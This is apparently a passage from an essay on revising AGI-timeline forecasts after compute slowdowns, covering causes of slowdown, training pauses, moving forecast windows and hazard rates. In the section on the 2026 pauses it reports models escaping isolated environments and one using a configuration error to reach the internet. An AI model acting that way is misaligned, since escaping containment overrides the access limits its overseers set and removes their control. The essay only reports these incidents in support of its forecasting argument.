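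The method is less reliable when the actual outcome was unlikely under the model. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 was below 4%. Keeping only a few unusual simulations makes the new forecast depend heavily on details that may be wrong, and such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the model. The project's forecasters examined possible causes of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They compared the February date with extrapolations that ran from mid-2027 to mid-2028 rather than simply adopting it.

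A forecaster in 2031 would have the same problem in reverse. If compute growth had slowed and AGI had not arrived, and a model from 2026 had given that combination only a 4% chance, she shouldn't trust the model's predictions for 2035 just because she had filtered them to match what happened.

### Why the cause matters

Compute growth could slow because of a chip shortage, as assumed so far, or because of disappointing AI, a war or recession, or a decision to hold back. Each cause calls for a different revision to the forecast. Rental prices and idle chips can help distinguish a shortage from weak demand, as the section on capital spending describes.

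Physical limits are the expected cause of a compute slowdown under the scaling-window argument. They are not direct evidence about whether scaling works, so the steps above apply without further changes. They would also be slow to lift because chip factories and lithography machines take a long time to build.

If developers have the chips for larger runs but those runs don't produce better AI, that is evidence against scaling itself, and the forecaster should reduce her belief in it even further. A fall in AI share prices isn't enough to show this, because investors can lose money by paying too much for a technology that is working well. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the market dropped sharply in November 2026, while AI systems were producing a rapid series of mathematical proofs.

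A war or recession might delay AGI without making it harder to reach. Todd thinks that if an invasion of Taiwan destroyed its chip factories, new ones in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years, and the conflict might even lead to massive investment in AI. Fast compute growth could then resume. A lasting recession would be harder to interpret because investors might cut spending on AI even if it worked, but weak AI revenue might also have helped cause the recession.

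The table applies the same starting beliefs as before to one version of each story. "Slow growth" means that both compute and algorithms slow.

| Cause | What happens | Belief that scaling is enough, start of 2031 | AGI by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Fast growth until the end of 2030, then slow growth | 25% | 21% |
| Poor returns | Same dates, with results three times as likely if a new idea is needed | 10% | 17% |
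| War | Slow growth in 2029–2032, then fast growth again | 33% | 32% |
| Worldwide pause | No progress in 2029–2032, then fast growth again | 37% | 27% |

A forecaster who knew only that compute growth was slow and AGI hadn't arrived couldn't tell which row applied, so her belief in scaling could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 37%. The chances of AGI differ less between rows than belief in scaling does, because a new idea could still arrive in any of them. In the last row, two more years without progress also narrow the difference.

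Several causes may operate together, so she can give each one a probability and take a weighted average of the last column. If she gives physical limits 60%, poor returns 20%, and the other two 10% each, the average is about 22%. That is close to the figure for physical limits alone, so the cause affects her 2035 forecast less than it affects her view of scaling. It would matter more for dates after 2035, because growth could have recovered from a war or a pause by then.

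### The pauses of 2026 and the calls for pacing

Deliberate restraint was largely hypothetical when many of the forecasts above were first made. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI said its pause in reinforcement learning was two weeks long. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

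OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and also stopped the company's internal use of its frontier models.

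These pauses were too short to affect any of the tests. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises by less than half a point in 11 days, and the margin of error for one model is several points. OpenAI's two pauses together held the ECI back by about one point at most. Data centres kept opening and suppliers kept delivering chips during the pauses, so they should hardly show up in the yearly compute figures either.

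A longer or wider pause would be different, and people are now proposing one. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published two essays on "pacing" the frontier, and the second lists five things that legislation should include. OpenAI has suggested that one way for developers to judge and pace progress is to track their base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

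If such a plan took effect, it would suspend most of the tests in the earlier sections. Slow growth in training runs would no longer support premise 2, because developers would have chosen it. Progress in capability might slow because an agreement limited it, which would be little evidence about premise 3. Another year without AGI would no longer count much against scaling, because nobody would have tried to build it at full speed. The problem would be worst if regulators limited the same measure a forecaster used in her test. For example, a cap on yearly improvements in perplexity would produce smooth, slow progress in perplexity whatever the underlying technology could do.

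The simplest way to account for a pause in frontier training is to exclude the paused time from the forecast. If all the leading developers halt frontier training for 2029, a test due at the end of 2030 moves to the end of 2031, and the forecaster leaves out 2029 when calculating the probability that AGI has not arrived. If only some developers pause, the forecaster should exclude only part of that time. When one company stops while four others continue, for example, the others' results still count, and progress at the frontier may hardly change.

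Shifting the forecast later by the length of a pause isn't quite enough, because conditions would change during the pause. If only training stops, chips keep accumulating. If the stock of compute tripled during a year-long pause, developers could resume with much larger runs than before, and researchers would have had a year to develop ideas in small experiments. The hazard rate could therefore be unusually high just after the pause ends. If an agreement also limited chip production or data-centre construction, there would be much less catching up.

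A pause is also more likely when AGI looks close. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which models had become good enough at hacking to get past their restrictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or distant, and puts the chance of a worldwide pause at 50% if it is near and 10% if it is distant. Seeing a pause should raise her probability that AGI is near from 50% to 83%. She would then expect no AGI during the pause and a high chance of it soon afterwards, which is almost the opposite of how she should respond to poor returns.

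A forecaster should be somewhat suspicious when a company says it is cutting training out of caution, because a company with disappointing results has an obvious reason to say the same thing. A binding rule that several companies obey at once is much better evidence of restraint than one company's statement, and so is a pause with published conditions for ending it.

Pauses also affect how to score the forecasts in the table above, because Todd's odds and the AI Futures Project's dates both assume no large deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a two-year pause in 2027, neither forecast should be scored as a failure or credited with predicting what would have happened without the pause.

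### Moving the window after the fact

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, a forecaster who only then extends her window to 2033 gives her hypothesis more credit than it deserves, even if her arguments are reasonable. The leading laboratories may still be gaining a larger share of the world's chips, and new compute takes a year or two to affect released models, but she could have made both arguments in 2026.

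The forecaster originally gave the scaling hypothesis a 70% chance of producing AGI in the four years to the end of 2030. If she now spreads that 70% over seven years, to the end of 2033, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 under that hypothesis drops to 50%. Her belief in scaling then falls to 36% instead of 25%, although she has observed nothing new. To extend the window fairly, she would have to go back and lower the probability she gave to the earlier years, including in any public record of her forecasts.

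Skeptics complain more broadly that predictions that AI will soon accelerate rapidly fit almost any level of present performance, and that people were already making them before ChatGPT. The best answer is a forecast specific enough to be proven wrong. Lee describes how the *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions each year, counting a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them come true. By its own account, two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. Its "AGI 2027" will be hard to grade this way without a definition.

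A forecast doesn't necessarily fail when its headline date passes without AGI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published the scenario, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably come after it. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier when the evidence changed, so they weren't just postponing a failed prediction. Readers need the whole distribution, not just the year in the title, to judge such a forecast.

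A forecaster's median can keep moving later without bad faith. With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the median date of AGI is always between six and seven years away. Someone who held that view from 2027 to 2031 would move her median about four years later without changing the hazard rate. She would still need to explain why four years without AGI hadn't made her doubt the 10%.

### Slow doesn't mean far

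A slowdown in compute growth means developers approach AGI more slowly, but it isn't evidence that they have further to go. A forecaster who thought AGI was one order of magnitude of effective compute away in 2030 has no reason to change that to five just because ASML can't build enough machines. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 1.5x a year, that order of magnitude takes about three years instead of one.

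Even at the slower rate of 1.5x a year, compute would grow 58-fold in the ten years to the end of 2040. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow by 6.5 orders of magnitude, equal to nearly seven years of growth at the old pace. If algorithmic progress slowed as well, effective compute would grow by 3.5 orders of magnitude, equal to less than four years at that pace.

If AGI is within three orders of magnitude, it arrives before 2040 even on the slower path. If it could be anywhere within the next ten orders of magnitude, the chance of reaching it by then is 65% if algorithms keep improving at the same pace and 35% if they don't. Under the earlier mix of beliefs, in which AGI probably needs a new idea that has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the chance by the end of 2040 is about 37–42%. Someone who thinks AGI is very likely by 2040 even after a slowdown therefore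 has to believe that no new idea is needed, or that the chance of finding one is much higher than 3% a year.
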